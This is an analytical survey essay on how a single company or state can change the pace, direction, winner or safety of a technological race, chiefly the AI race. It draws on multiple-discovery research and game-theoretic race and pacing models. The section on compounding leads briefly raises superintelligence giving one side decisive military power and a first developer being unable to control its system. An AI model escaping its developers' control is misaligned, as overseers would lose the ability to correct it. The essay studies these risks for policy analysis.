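# How far any single actor can shape the outcome of a contested technological race

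## What it means for one actor to shape a race

A technological race is a contest in which several actors develop the same technology and each gains by being ahead. The actors may be states, as when Britain and Germany built battleships against each other before 1914, or companies, laboratories or single inventors. The best-known current race is the competition to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI). Scholars have long disagreed about how much any one participant matters. Some think a determined company or government can speed a race up, slow it down or change its direction. Others think that if one participant had not done the work, another soon would have.

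The frontier is the highest capability that any racer has reached at a given time. A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability, so it is measured in months or years rather than test scores. A race, as defined here, needs no finish line, only an advantage to whoever is ahead. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) object to calling AI competition a race because it has no endpoint like the Moon landing in the space race, and a temporary lead settles little. They still think an American lead is worth having, so AI competition meets the definition used here. "Winning" an open-ended race means being ahead when it matters.

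One actor might change four things about a race: its pace, its direction, its winner, and its conduct, meaning the care that racers take. If a leading developer stops work for a month, every later advance may arrive a month late. An actor can change a race's direction by influencing what kind of technology its rivals build. After OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, competitors turned to the same method. An actor can also affect who wins. Google published the transformer, the design on which today's language models rest, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. As for conduct, a company that publishes its safety tests may lead its rivals to run them too.

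An actor is decisive for one of these outcomes if the outcome would have been lastingly different had that actor acted otherwise. Prominence is a poor guide to this. A company can do nearly all the visible work in a race without being decisive if a second company with the same plans is a month behind. An obscure supplier that is the only maker of a necessary part can be decisive. Whether an actor is decisive therefore depends largely on replaceability, meaning how soon and how fully others would do what the actor declines to do.

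### Simultaneous discovery

The classic evidence on replaceability comes from the history of invention. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both arrived at calculus, Darwin and Wallace at natural selection, and Bell and Gray at the telephone. Ogburn and Thomas took the list to show that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is. A list of things invented only once would prove little against this view, because nobody has a reason to reinvent something once it is widely known.

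Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, turned the observation into a general hypothesis. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the same problem. Two years earlier, he had gone further and argued that all discoveries are in principle multiple, and that those made only once are the "residual cases" that need a special explanation (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Henry Cavendish's work comes close to a natural experiment, because many of his results remained unknown after his death and other scientists made the same discoveries without him. In technology, according to surveys of hundreds of significant inventions reported in Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, two or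 more teams independently made almost every invention, and the exceptions often began as accidents.

Lists of this kind prove that duplication happens, but they don't show how often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects attempts to measure the rate, and the estimates are low. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already anticipated their current project, which Clancy converts to a risk of roughly 2.5% over a project's whole life. In structural biology, researchers deposit finished protein models confidentially before they publish, and these records show duplicate efforts for 2.9% of proteins. About 0.02% of US patent applications were involved in formal disputes at the patent office over who invented something first.

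Clancy then applies these rates to an idea that its discoverer drops. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2% a year, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is 67% (0.98^20). At 3% a year, it is 54%. An idea picked at random is therefore not very replaceable.

Important ideas are more likely to be rediscovered, provided that people can see their importance in advance. Proteins whose structures were expected to earn many citations drew far more research groups, and the busiest cluster of proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the median one. If an important idea had a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, a figure Clancy assumes rather than measures, the chance of it going twenty years without rediscovery would fall to 12%. He concludes that the central ideas in human knowledge are robust but the peripheral ones are not. The ideas most at risk are those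 that look important only afterwards, because few people are working on them.

*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), a newer and much larger count, comes closer to Merton's view. It covers more than 40 million journal articles and treats papers as multiple discoveries when they independently displaced the same older work in later citations. On this measure, breakthroughs do come in multiples, but a few have very many co-discoverers, giving the distribution a long tail that doesn't fit the simple random (Poisson) pattern Merton had assumed. The criterion is looser than the ones Clancy reviews, since two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same idea. It may nevertheless be better for studying a race, because a rival needs something that does the same job, not an exact copy.

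Racers, by definition, pursue something whose value they can already see, so the central goals of a race are on Clancy's trunk, where replaceability is high. An unexpected method that one laboratory stumbles on may be much further out, where replaceability is lower.

### Competition and those who abstain

The evidence on multiple discovery bears on whether someone will find a technology, but not on whether they could then choose not to pursue it. Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, addressed that second question in a 2015 paper on technological determinism. The term refers to a family of claims that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Critics mostly use it to dismiss a theory, but Dafoe thought the idea valuable and proposed a mechanism for it, which he called military–economic adaptationism.

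Competition alone can lead everyone to adopt a technology, without any inner force in the technology itself. If a technology makes its adopters richer or better armed, a state or company that declines it falls behind. In time it either adopts the technology or loses territory, customers or independence. Either way the abstainers disappear, and a historian looking back sees a world in which everyone took the same path, even if many of them would have preferred another.

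Milner and Solstad make a related argument about states in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid vulnerability to attack or coercion, and that leaders push adoption harder when competition among states is more intense. If that is right, the pressure Dafoe describes varies over time, and actors have more room to abstain when competition is weaker. However, Milner and Solstad study adoption, and most states adopt technology that others invented, so a state may eventually have to use a technology without having had to speed its development.

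Dafoe limited the claim, arguing that determinist accounts and accounts that stress human choice can both hold, depending mainly on the scale of analysis. Competition may leave few paths open across the whole system of states over a century, but the timing and design of a technology can still depend on particular people within one industry over five years.

The 1922 list includes both the telephone and the laws of heredity as multiples. Bell's and Gray's telephone filings were hours apart, while Mendel presented the laws of heredity in 1865 and three other botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Those gaps are very different for anyone racing, so the claim that "somebody would have done it" is incomplete without a date.

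The best evidence on design comes from periods when politics split the scientific world. Clancy describes research which found that during the First World War, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the subjects of the two sides' papers drifted further apart each year. In the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built whole fields that Americans had barely entered. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might help. When he asked a Soviet colleague, he learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such questions. Work in a technological race would probably diverge less, because racers pursue a common target and watch one another closely, whereas mathematicians choose their own problems.

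### A pause and a lead

A short calculation connects replaceability to the most discussed act open to a leader, the unilateral pause: a halt or delay by one racer without any matching promise from the others. Suppose that all racers move at the same constant speed and ignore each other. The leader is L months ahead of the nearest follower and stops for P months. The delay to the frontier is then the smaller of the two numbers:

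delay = min(P, L)

If an actor with a three-month lead pauses for a month and a half, it loses half of its lead but is still ahead when it resumes work. The frontier stands still during the pause, and every advance after it comes a month and a half late.

If the leader instead pauses for twelve months, the follower catches up after three and then advances the frontier itself. The pause delays the frontier by only three months but leaves the leader nine months behind, so it affects who wins far more than how fast the technology advances.

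Both delays are small, but they are permanent in this simple world, so they meet the test of a lasting difference. Whether they matter depends on what people do with the time. Advocates of pacing, which means slowing capability development without stopping it so that safety work can keep up, would want to know whether six weeks is enough to finish that work.

The formula rests on assumptions that may not hold in real races, and formal models of races examine several of them. Rivals may speed up. If the follower sees a chance to catch up and works 50% faster throughout the twelve-month pause, it draws level after two months, and by the end the frontier is three months ahead of where it would have been without the pause. Rivals may also slow down if they were racing out of fear of the leader. Or the leader may persuade them to stop as well, which can extend the delay from three months towards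 the full twelve.

Followers may also have been drafting, that is, gaining speed by copying, buying or learning what the leader has already produced. Suppose the follower keeps its usual speed while it catches up and then, with nothing left to copy, moves at half speed. It reaches the old frontier after three months and covers only four and a half months' worth of progress in the remaining nine. When the pause ends, the frontier is seven and a half months late instead of three. (The speeds in these examples are illustrations, not estimates.)

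OpenAI's o1 shows why drafting makes replaceability hard to measure. Arbel and Tokson recount that OpenAI released the model in September 2024 while disclosing little about its methods, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same type, four months later. That gap is a fair measure of OpenAI's lead, but a poor guide to how long the world would have waited for such a model without OpenAI, because competitors learned from the release that the approach worked and was worth funding. Without OpenAI, the wait might have been much longer, or another laboratory might have been weeks away, and we cannot tell which from the four-month gap.

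Finally, leads may compound. The usual argument is that an AI system good enough to improve itself would put its owner beyond competitors' reach. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, citing diminishing returns and the limits of hardware and electricity, and they expect competitors to catch up once their own systems begin improving themselves. If each racer's speed depends only on how capable its own systems are, a follower three months behind stays three months behind, although those three months may come to cover an enormous difference in capability. The lead in time grows only if the leader gains something the follower will not have on reaching the same stage, such as first claim on scarce chips. A wide enough gap in time or capability could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overrule all rivals.

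### The AI race in late 2026

The companies at or near the frontier are mostly American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Arbel and Tokson describe the laboratories as trading places on the leaderboards from month to month, which implies that their leads are short. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Alibaba. They benefit from the American companies' work in part through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. American companies also learn from Chinese ones. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built it.

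The United States and China are the two leading states. The stated aim of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", is dominance. American officials and lobbyists regularly cite China as the reason to regulate AI companies lightly. Most other governments take part as customers, regulators or hosts of suppliers.

The suppliers are fewer than the developers. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that train frontier models, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. These machines are a chokepoint, meaning an input that many need, few can supply and nobody can soon replace. Arbel and Tokson say that knowledge about AI leaks quickly, but they treat this kind of lithography as an exception because the advantage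 lies in factories, capital and manufacturing know-how that published papers don't convey.

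## Race models: how rivals respond to one racer's choice

The formula for a unilateral pause, min(P, L), assumes that rivals keep to the same speed whatever the leader does. Since the late 1970s economists have built models of races in which rivals react, mostly to understand competition for patents. In the simplest of them, several firms pursue one invention, and the first to find it takes the whole prize. Nobody knows in advance when that will happen. Each firm has a discovery rate, h, which is its chance of success per unit of time for as long as nobody has succeeded, and a firm that spends more has a higher h. Two results follow:

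expected wait = 1 / (sum of all the firms' rates)

one firm's chance of winning = its own rate / (sum of all the firms' rates)

Suppose that five firms each have a success rate of 0.1 a year, which is close to a one-in-ten chance of succeeding in any given year. The expected wait for the first success is two years, and each firm has a 20% chance of winning. If one firm leaves and the other four carry on as before, the wait grows by 25%, to two and a half years. One firm's exit would lengthen the wait by about 5% in a field of twenty and double it in a field of two.

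### When firms pay for research

The other four firms would probably change their research effort, and whether they increase or reduce it depends on when they pay for it. Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) assumes that each firm sinks its whole investment at the start. With one rival fewer, each remaining firm is more likely to earn that investment back, so it invests more. Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980) instead assumes that firms pay continuously until one wins, which reverses the reaction. A firm still in the race has a chance of winning later. With fewer rivals, that chance is worth more and the firm gains less from winning today, so it works more slowly.

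Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, wrote both models in the same notation. His equations show how much their predictions differ when one of five firms drops out, costs rise with the square of effort, and firms do not discount the future. If the four remaining firms did not respond, the wait for a discovery would lengthen by 25%. In Loury's model, each of them raises its discovery rate by 8%, and the wait lengthens by 15%. In Lee and Wilde's, each lowers its rate by about 4%, and the wait lengthens by 30%.

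The rivals do not make up the whole loss in either model, so if no new firms can enter, a firm that leaves always delays the discovery somewhat. Loury also considered free entry, where new firms join until they can expect no profit from doing so. When a firm leaves such a race, another takes its place, and the expected wait returns to what it was. Even without new entrants, the delay may not be a pure loss, because Loury found that each firm invests more than is best for society. Each firm ignores how its own effort reduces everyone else's chance of winning.

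Real costs are a mix of upfront and running costs. An AI company sinks money in data centres and also pays salaries for as long as it stays in the race. Vickers tried to combine the two models, with equipment bought at the outset and researchers on a running payroll, but could not establish whether more rivals would raise or lower a firm's effort. He also thought it somewhat misleading to call the two results opposites. Firms choose their total spending in Loury's model and their rate of spending in Lee and Wilde's, and a firm that spends faster in a crowded race may still spend less overall because the race ends sooner. The disagreement does not make a very large difference to the pace of a race. In this example, the delay ranges from 15% to 30% depending on how rivals react, but can range from nothing to 100% depending on the number of rivals and the ease of entry.

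### Leads that end the contest

Vickers's more basic objection was that these are not properly models of races, because in a race past effort counts. In both models a firm's chance of discovery depends only on its current effort. A firm that has worked for ten years is no nearer to success than one that has just started, so nobody can be ahead. A pause therefore has little effect. If one of the five firms stops for a year and then returns, the expected wait grows by only about two months, and if the race is still open the firm resumes on equal terms.

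When knowledge accumulates during a race, the size of a firm's lead affects how its rivals respond. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert's (2006) survey of the economics of innovation, describes models by Drew Fudenberg and co-authors (1983) and by Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1985) in which a firm is certain to make the discovery once its total research passes a threshold. Firms that are close together compete hard, but a firm that is far enough behind gives up because it knows that the leader would match any extra effort and still finish first.

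Suppose firms are competing for a prize worth 10, each research step costs 3, and no firm can complete more than one step a month. A firm that needs three steps would spend 9 to win the prize if it were alone. But if a rival needs only two steps, the rival will finish a month earlier. The firm would then spend 9 and win nothing, so it does not start.

A racer with a sufficient lead can set its own pace, as though the follower did not exist. It can slow down without being overtaken, provided that it does not slow down so much that the follower thinks it can win again. Whether a lead is sufficient depends on its size and, in Vickers's account of the joint work, on how much each racer values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research. An eager and efficient firm can therefore hold the stronger position from slightly behind. A racer whose only aim is to stop its rival from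 winning also has some advantage.

Luck makes followers harder to discourage. Harris and Vickers (1987), among others, modelled races with several stages and some chance in each, so a follower has a reason to stay in because it can still catch or overtake the leader. The leader still tends to invest at least as much as the follower and to win more often. In one model in Vickers's thesis, the prize goes to the first player to get a certain number of stages ahead. Both players try hard when they are level and ease off markedly once one leads. So if a leader pauses to slow the race and the follower draws level, both may then work harder than before and lose some of the time the pause gained.

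Gilbert also describes simulations by Doraszelski (2003) in which a lead can make the follower try harder. In these simulations, a firm's accumulated knowledge raises its chance of discovery, so the leader may rely on what it already knows while the follower spends more to catch up. If experience brings diminishing returns, the follower always outspends the leader. In theory, then, whether followers respond to a lead by quitting or by trying harder depends on the particular technology, including how chancy discovery is and how much experience contributes to it.

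In an open-ended race, the winner of one round starts the next from a new position. Vickers modelled two firms that compete for one patent after another, and found that intense competition in selling their products can make one firm increasingly dominant, while milder competition lets the two leapfrog each other. The outcome depends on which firm has more to gain from the next invention. When price competition is intense, a firm with lower costs usually gains more from extending its advantage than the weaker firm gains from overtaking it.

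### Choosing how careful to be

Unlike patent models, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) accounts for how racers behave. It models AI development as a race in which teams can get ahead by taking less care. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on skimping on safety.

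Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team would want to change its choice on its own.

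If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. Against this, the team would have won one time in n anyway, and it now runs ε more risk when it does. Gain and loss balance at

s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams cut the most corners.

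If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on Δ, its margin over the second team. The second team could win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which would then be its chance of a success worth 1. If it stands aside, it gets (1 − e)s. It prefers to stand aside when s is no higher than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the level that the leader chooses. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

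| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, the danger is lower when there are fewer teams, when they are less hostile to each other and, more surprisingly, when they don't know where they stand in the race. A leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners that it would lack if it knew nothing. This suggests that a single team could increase the danger merely by revealing its progress, although the model compares complete ignorance with complete knowledge and doesn't cover the case in which only one team reveals its progress.

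Extra teams usually make disaster more likely, but they make it less likely when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, because the winner is then unlikely to be a weak team. With capability weighted heavily (μ = 6) and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a team that insists on full safety whatever the others do, but their model can include one. When two teams race with μ = 1, full enmity and no information about capability, both normally choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team commits to s = 1 and the other knows it, the other's best choice rises to about 0.82, because it can give up less safety and still have a good chance of winning. This rival wins two times in three, and the chance of disaster falls to 12%. So one cautious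 team can remove most of the danger in a race of two, and much of the reduction comes from its effect on the rival. In a race of five, the cautious team almost never wins, the other four race as if it had left, and the chance of disaster falls only from 80% to 75%.

If capabilities are public, however, a cautious leader can lose the race. Suppose again that there are two teams with full enmity, and that the leader's margin is 0.2. In equilibrium, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If it insists on full safety, the second team wins by setting its own safety level just under 0.8. The chance of disaster then falls to just over 20%.

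Now suppose the lead is 0.8. The leader could win with a safety of 0.8 and a 20% chance of disaster. If it insists on full safety, the second team can overtake it, but only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, and a team with full enmity will do so. The chance of disaster is then above 80%. Under these assumptions, an absolute commitment to full safety reduces the danger when the lead is below one half and increases it when the lead is between one half and 1. A leader with a lead of 0.8 would do better to choose a safety of 0.8, the most its lead allows.

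I don't put much weight on the exact figures, since nobody can say what a safety level of 0.8 would mean for a real laboratory.

The teams also choose only once, so Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, class the model as a static game. When racers face a shared danger and can respond to each other's moves, they sometimes hold back together.

### Imitation and position

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, studied the same temptation with an evolutionary model, in which players copy whatever behaviour earns more and the modeller watches which behaviour spreads. Players meet in pairs and race through a fixed number of steps towards a large prize, collecting small benefits on the way. A safe player bears a cost at every step. An unsafe player avoids the cost and moves s times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything.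 (The letter s now means speed, not safety.)

In a short race the final prize outweighs everything else. If all players are safe, each pair shares the prize. If all are unsafe, they also share it, but s times as fast and with only a 1 − p chance of keeping it. Universal safety is therefore better for the players when

p > 1 − 1/s

but safe behaviour spreads only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

The 3 is the ratio of an unsafe player's winnings to a safe player's, added up over one race against each type. An unsafe player wins half the prize against another unsafe player and all of it against a safe one, while a safe player wins half against another safe player and nothing against an unsafe one. If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where everyone would be better off safe but nearly everyone ends up unsafe.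 Below 33%, the players as a group do better when they are unsafe, so rules that enforce safety would make them worse off. The thresholds stay the same if the racers share the setback.

Some players in the model set an example by starting safely, then copy their opponent's previous move. In long races, where steady benefits matter more than a distant prize, these players and those who always play safe come to dominate. In short races, their presence does not change the thresholds. A company that hopes to lead by example would therefore have more success while its rivals believe the prize is far off.

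In this population every player races against every other, so none has more influence than another. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed the players on networks instead. On a square grid, where each player races against four neighbours, the results barely changed. On scale-free networks, where a few players have very many connections and most have few, unsafe behaviour became much rarer under nearly all conditions. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that governments could influence a whole population by intervening with a small minority of players.

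That would give a well-connected actor far more influence over how others behave than its size implies. However, the simulated populations had at least a hundred members, and it is doubtful that their patterns of imitation would hold for the handful of companies near the AI frontier, which study each other closely and do more than copy.

### Leads that compound

None of these models includes a technology that speeds up its own development, as AI may. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the early stages of such an "intelligence explosion" are arguably already visible in the work of AI coding agents.

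If two developers are three months apart and each adds 10 points of capability a month, the gap stays at 30 points. If capability instead speeds up research so that each developer's score doubles every three months, a leader at 200 points and a follower at 100 will reach 3,200 and 1,600 after a year. The gap grows from 100 points to 1,600, although the follower is still three months behind.

With faster feedback, the same three-month lead produces a larger gap in capability. Suppose the first doubling takes eight months, the second four, the third two, and so on. After fifteen months the leader has doubled its capability four times, while the follower, at month twelve of the same path, has doubled its capability twice. About three weeks later the leader has completed six doublings and the follower still only two, though doubling times cannot keep shrinking like this forever.

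The lead in time also grows if the leader gets the best chips and doubles every three months, while the follower needs four. If the follower starts one doubling behind, the gap grows from four months to eight months, or two doublings, after a year.

The argument for an outright win is that the leader's systems at some point become so much better than its rivals' that it can overrule them, and it acts before they catch up. Rendall and colleagues report fears that a superintelligent system could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage, which its rivals could not undo by reaching the same capability three months later.

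Bottlenecks are a difficulty, because new ideas still have to pass through procurement and production. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of a century's technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of ordinary research. But if a missile defence takes two years to build, the follower will have the same designs long before the leader finishes it. The leader would need production to speed up along with research, or a weapon that requires no factory, so the objection is weaker for cyberattacks than for missile defences. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues also cite, argues that nuclear states could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

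Diffusion reduces the lead itself. In the earlier example, the leader's better chips add a third of a month to its lead every month. If the follower closes a tenth of the remaining lead each month by drafting, the two effects balance at a lead of just over three months, and the lead never grows beyond that. Theft can be more abrupt, since a spy who copies a finished system removes most of the lead in one step, provided that the spy's country has the computers to run it. A leader that wants its advantage to compound must therefore keep secrets as well as do research, and how well AI developers can keep secrets is an empirical question. It is also possible that nobody wins, because the first developer to build a superintelligence may be unable to control it.

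Rivals may act on the prospect of a decisive advantage even if it is unlikely. In both Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's, a larger prize makes every firm work harder, and total dominance is the largest prize possible. Rendall and colleagues fear that the mere possibility of a decisive advantage could set off an intense arms race between the United States and China. A government that thinks the first to finish will rule the rest has little reason to stop when a rival pauses, and a strong reason to use the time to overtake it.

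## Models in which a disaster would hit every racer

If one racer's haste could ruin everybody, its rivals have their own reason to hold back. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* face such a disaster, but they choose only once. In several newer models, the racers can see what the others do and react, so if one pauses, the rest may stop too or may overtake it.

### A race against a safety threshold

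In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which followed the September 2026 calls for pacing, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, so a firm at full speed outruns it. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster arrives at some hazard rate (a chance per unit of time) and permanently ends both firms' profits. Even after a pause, systems already above the threshold stay dangerous until the threshold catches up.

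Until a disaster happens, each firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. Research costs nothing in the model, so a firm's only reasons to slow down are the danger and how its rival would respond.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, if the firms are level with each other and at the threshold, they advance together at speed g, so they never run any risk. If they are level but slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. A firm that is behind always races until it draws level. The leader picks a distance above the threshold, races to that point if necessary, and then waits until safety or its rival catches up.

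A leader may give up the extra profit from its lead and wait for its rival to catch up, because the two firms will pace together once they are level, making the future safe. If safety is too far behind, the wait would be long and dangerous, so the leader prefers to race on.

### Three regions of risk

The case of a constant hazard λ above the threshold is easy to work through. Suppose that time is in years, g = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3. Two firms that race together see their profits grow by 20% a year, and two firms that pace together by 10%. Racing therefore brings 10 points of extra growth at the price of the hazard, and joint pacing pays more than joint racing when

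λ > (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.1 a year

which is roughly a one-in-ten chance of disaster each year.

This only compares payoffs, and a firm may still race when both would be better off pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs that determine which profiles are equilibria. Below the lower cutoff, which is the figure just given, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not, because either firm could do better by racing alone. Between that and the upper cutoff of (1 − g)α, or 0.25 a year in this example, both profiles are equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing at every stage is not.

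The cutoffs differ because the rival slows in one case and keeps racing in the other. When both firms slow to half speed, each loses 0.25 of growth from its own progress but avoids 0.15 of damage from its rival's, a net loss of 0.1. A leader that slows alone avoids none of that damage and loses the full 0.25, so it will slow only if the hazard it avoids is larger than that.

At a hazard of 0.2, which is in the middle region, firms that discount the future at 30% a year value joint pacing at 5 years of current profits and joint racing at 3.3 years. They could still end up racing, since each does best to race if it is sure the other always will.

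With the same figures, two firms that are level will wait for safety only if they are no more than about ten months of full-speed progress above the threshold. Beyond that, they would have to wait more than a year and a half at a hazard of 0.2, and they would rather race. A proposed pause that both firms would have accepted early on may therefore fail later, even though the danger is no less serious.

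An outsider could change the outcome by speeding up safety progress. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 would halve both cutoffs, and a hazard of 0.2 would then fall in the region where permanent racing is no longer stable. But if the hazard is not constant and rises in proportion to the frontier's distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close safety progress comes to full speed.

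### What a firm can secure by pausing alone

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with parameters in the middle region, the leader is exactly on the threshold and its rival is a little behind. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed and the rival does the same once it catches up, neither firm is ever in danger. If the rival keeps racing, the leader is safe for a short time but loses its lead, and its payoff is 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

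The loss from a failed attempt is only about 1.5%. By the paper's formulas, a successful attempt would be worth about 0.370, so a leader should be willing to try if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that its rival will follow. The odds would be worse for a firm that is level with its rival, because the rival would push the frontier above the threshold anyway.

A more general result concerns subgame perfect equilibria, in which no firm relies on a threat or promise it would not carry out. From a tie on the threshold, any firm can secure at least the payoff of joint racing by racing, whatever its rival does. If it pauses instead, the rival takes over the frontier, but a disaster would end the rival's profits too, so the rival has its own reason to limit the risk. That caution protects the firm that paused and can raise its guaranteed payoff. The rival can count on the same protection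 if it pauses at an earlier tie, which raises the guaranteed payoff again. This reasoning repeats until the guaranteed payoffs settle at a limit.

Fudenberg and Koh use this limit to derive a ceiling on the probability of disaster by any given date, which holds in every such equilibrium. The result requires that firms discount the future at a rate above α and that safety advance at more than half the maximum speed. The rival's self-interest then limits how much danger it will accept, but may not make it stop.

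### Hidden progress

All of this assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, outsiders can't see the new capability, and it produces neither profit nor risk. A firm that agreed to pace can race in secret for the length of the lag and keep the lead it builds, because a rival that starts racing when it discovers the breach can't catch up.

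A pacing arrangement can survive much more secrecy when the danger is greater. With the figures used above, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of four months at a hazard of 0.11, 22 months at 0.15 and more than four and a half years at 0.2. At hazards above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is just large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

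Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an embedded evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Openness had the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but teams in that model could use the information only to decide how many corners to cut. Firms that keep adjusting their speed can also use it to punish a breach.

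### When stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which both firms advance at full speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. The danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so the danger ends when the last firm stops.

In these models, the effect of one firm's decision to stop depends on when it stops. Early on, further progress raises a firm's profits by more than enough to offset the added risk, so if one firm stops, the other carries on alone. As the frontier advances, the hazard rises until a firm would rather stop too if its rival has stopped. At that point either firm can end the race by stopping, provided the other sees it at once. No equilibrium takes the frontier past that point, but competition may still take it a long way. In one example, a firm whose rival had made no progress would stop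 after 1.9 units of progress, while two competing firms may go on to 3.5.

If each firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. In the worked example, with time measured in years, racing brings disaster after one year on average. Racing until disaster is an equilibrium there only if news of a stop takes more than fifteen years on average to reach the rival. A firm that stops first gains so much if its rival eventually follows that even a small chance of this makes stopping worthwhile. Slow detection alone is therefore a weak explanation for a race when the technology is this dangerous.

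Fudenberg and Koh next model distrust by supposing that each firm might be a type that never stops. The outcome depends on trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is willing to stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, the firms may either stop together at once or race until disaster. When it is high, two firms that are both willing to stop very probably will. If news takes two years on average to arrive, their formulas put the minimum trust at about 9% for the two to stop together and 17% for one to stop first. At a hazard of 0.6 a year instead of 1, the second figure rises to 38%.

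Better information can make the outcome worse before it makes it better. When news travels fast, a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, but if both firms wait, neither stops. At a trust level of about 8%, stopping together no longer works if the average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped is below about 2.3 years, and stopping first is worthwhile only if that delay is below about seven months. Between those two delays, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium.

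### States and a moratorium

The case for racing between states usually rests on a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) shows that small changes to the payoffs undo this logic. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which the paper defines as AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task.) In the standard version, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. The paper lowers the value of racing alone to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate the others, and the value of mutual racing to 1, because of its dangers. A state then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, though it still does better to race against one that races. Only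 the order of these figures matters, and it is based on judgement, not measurement.

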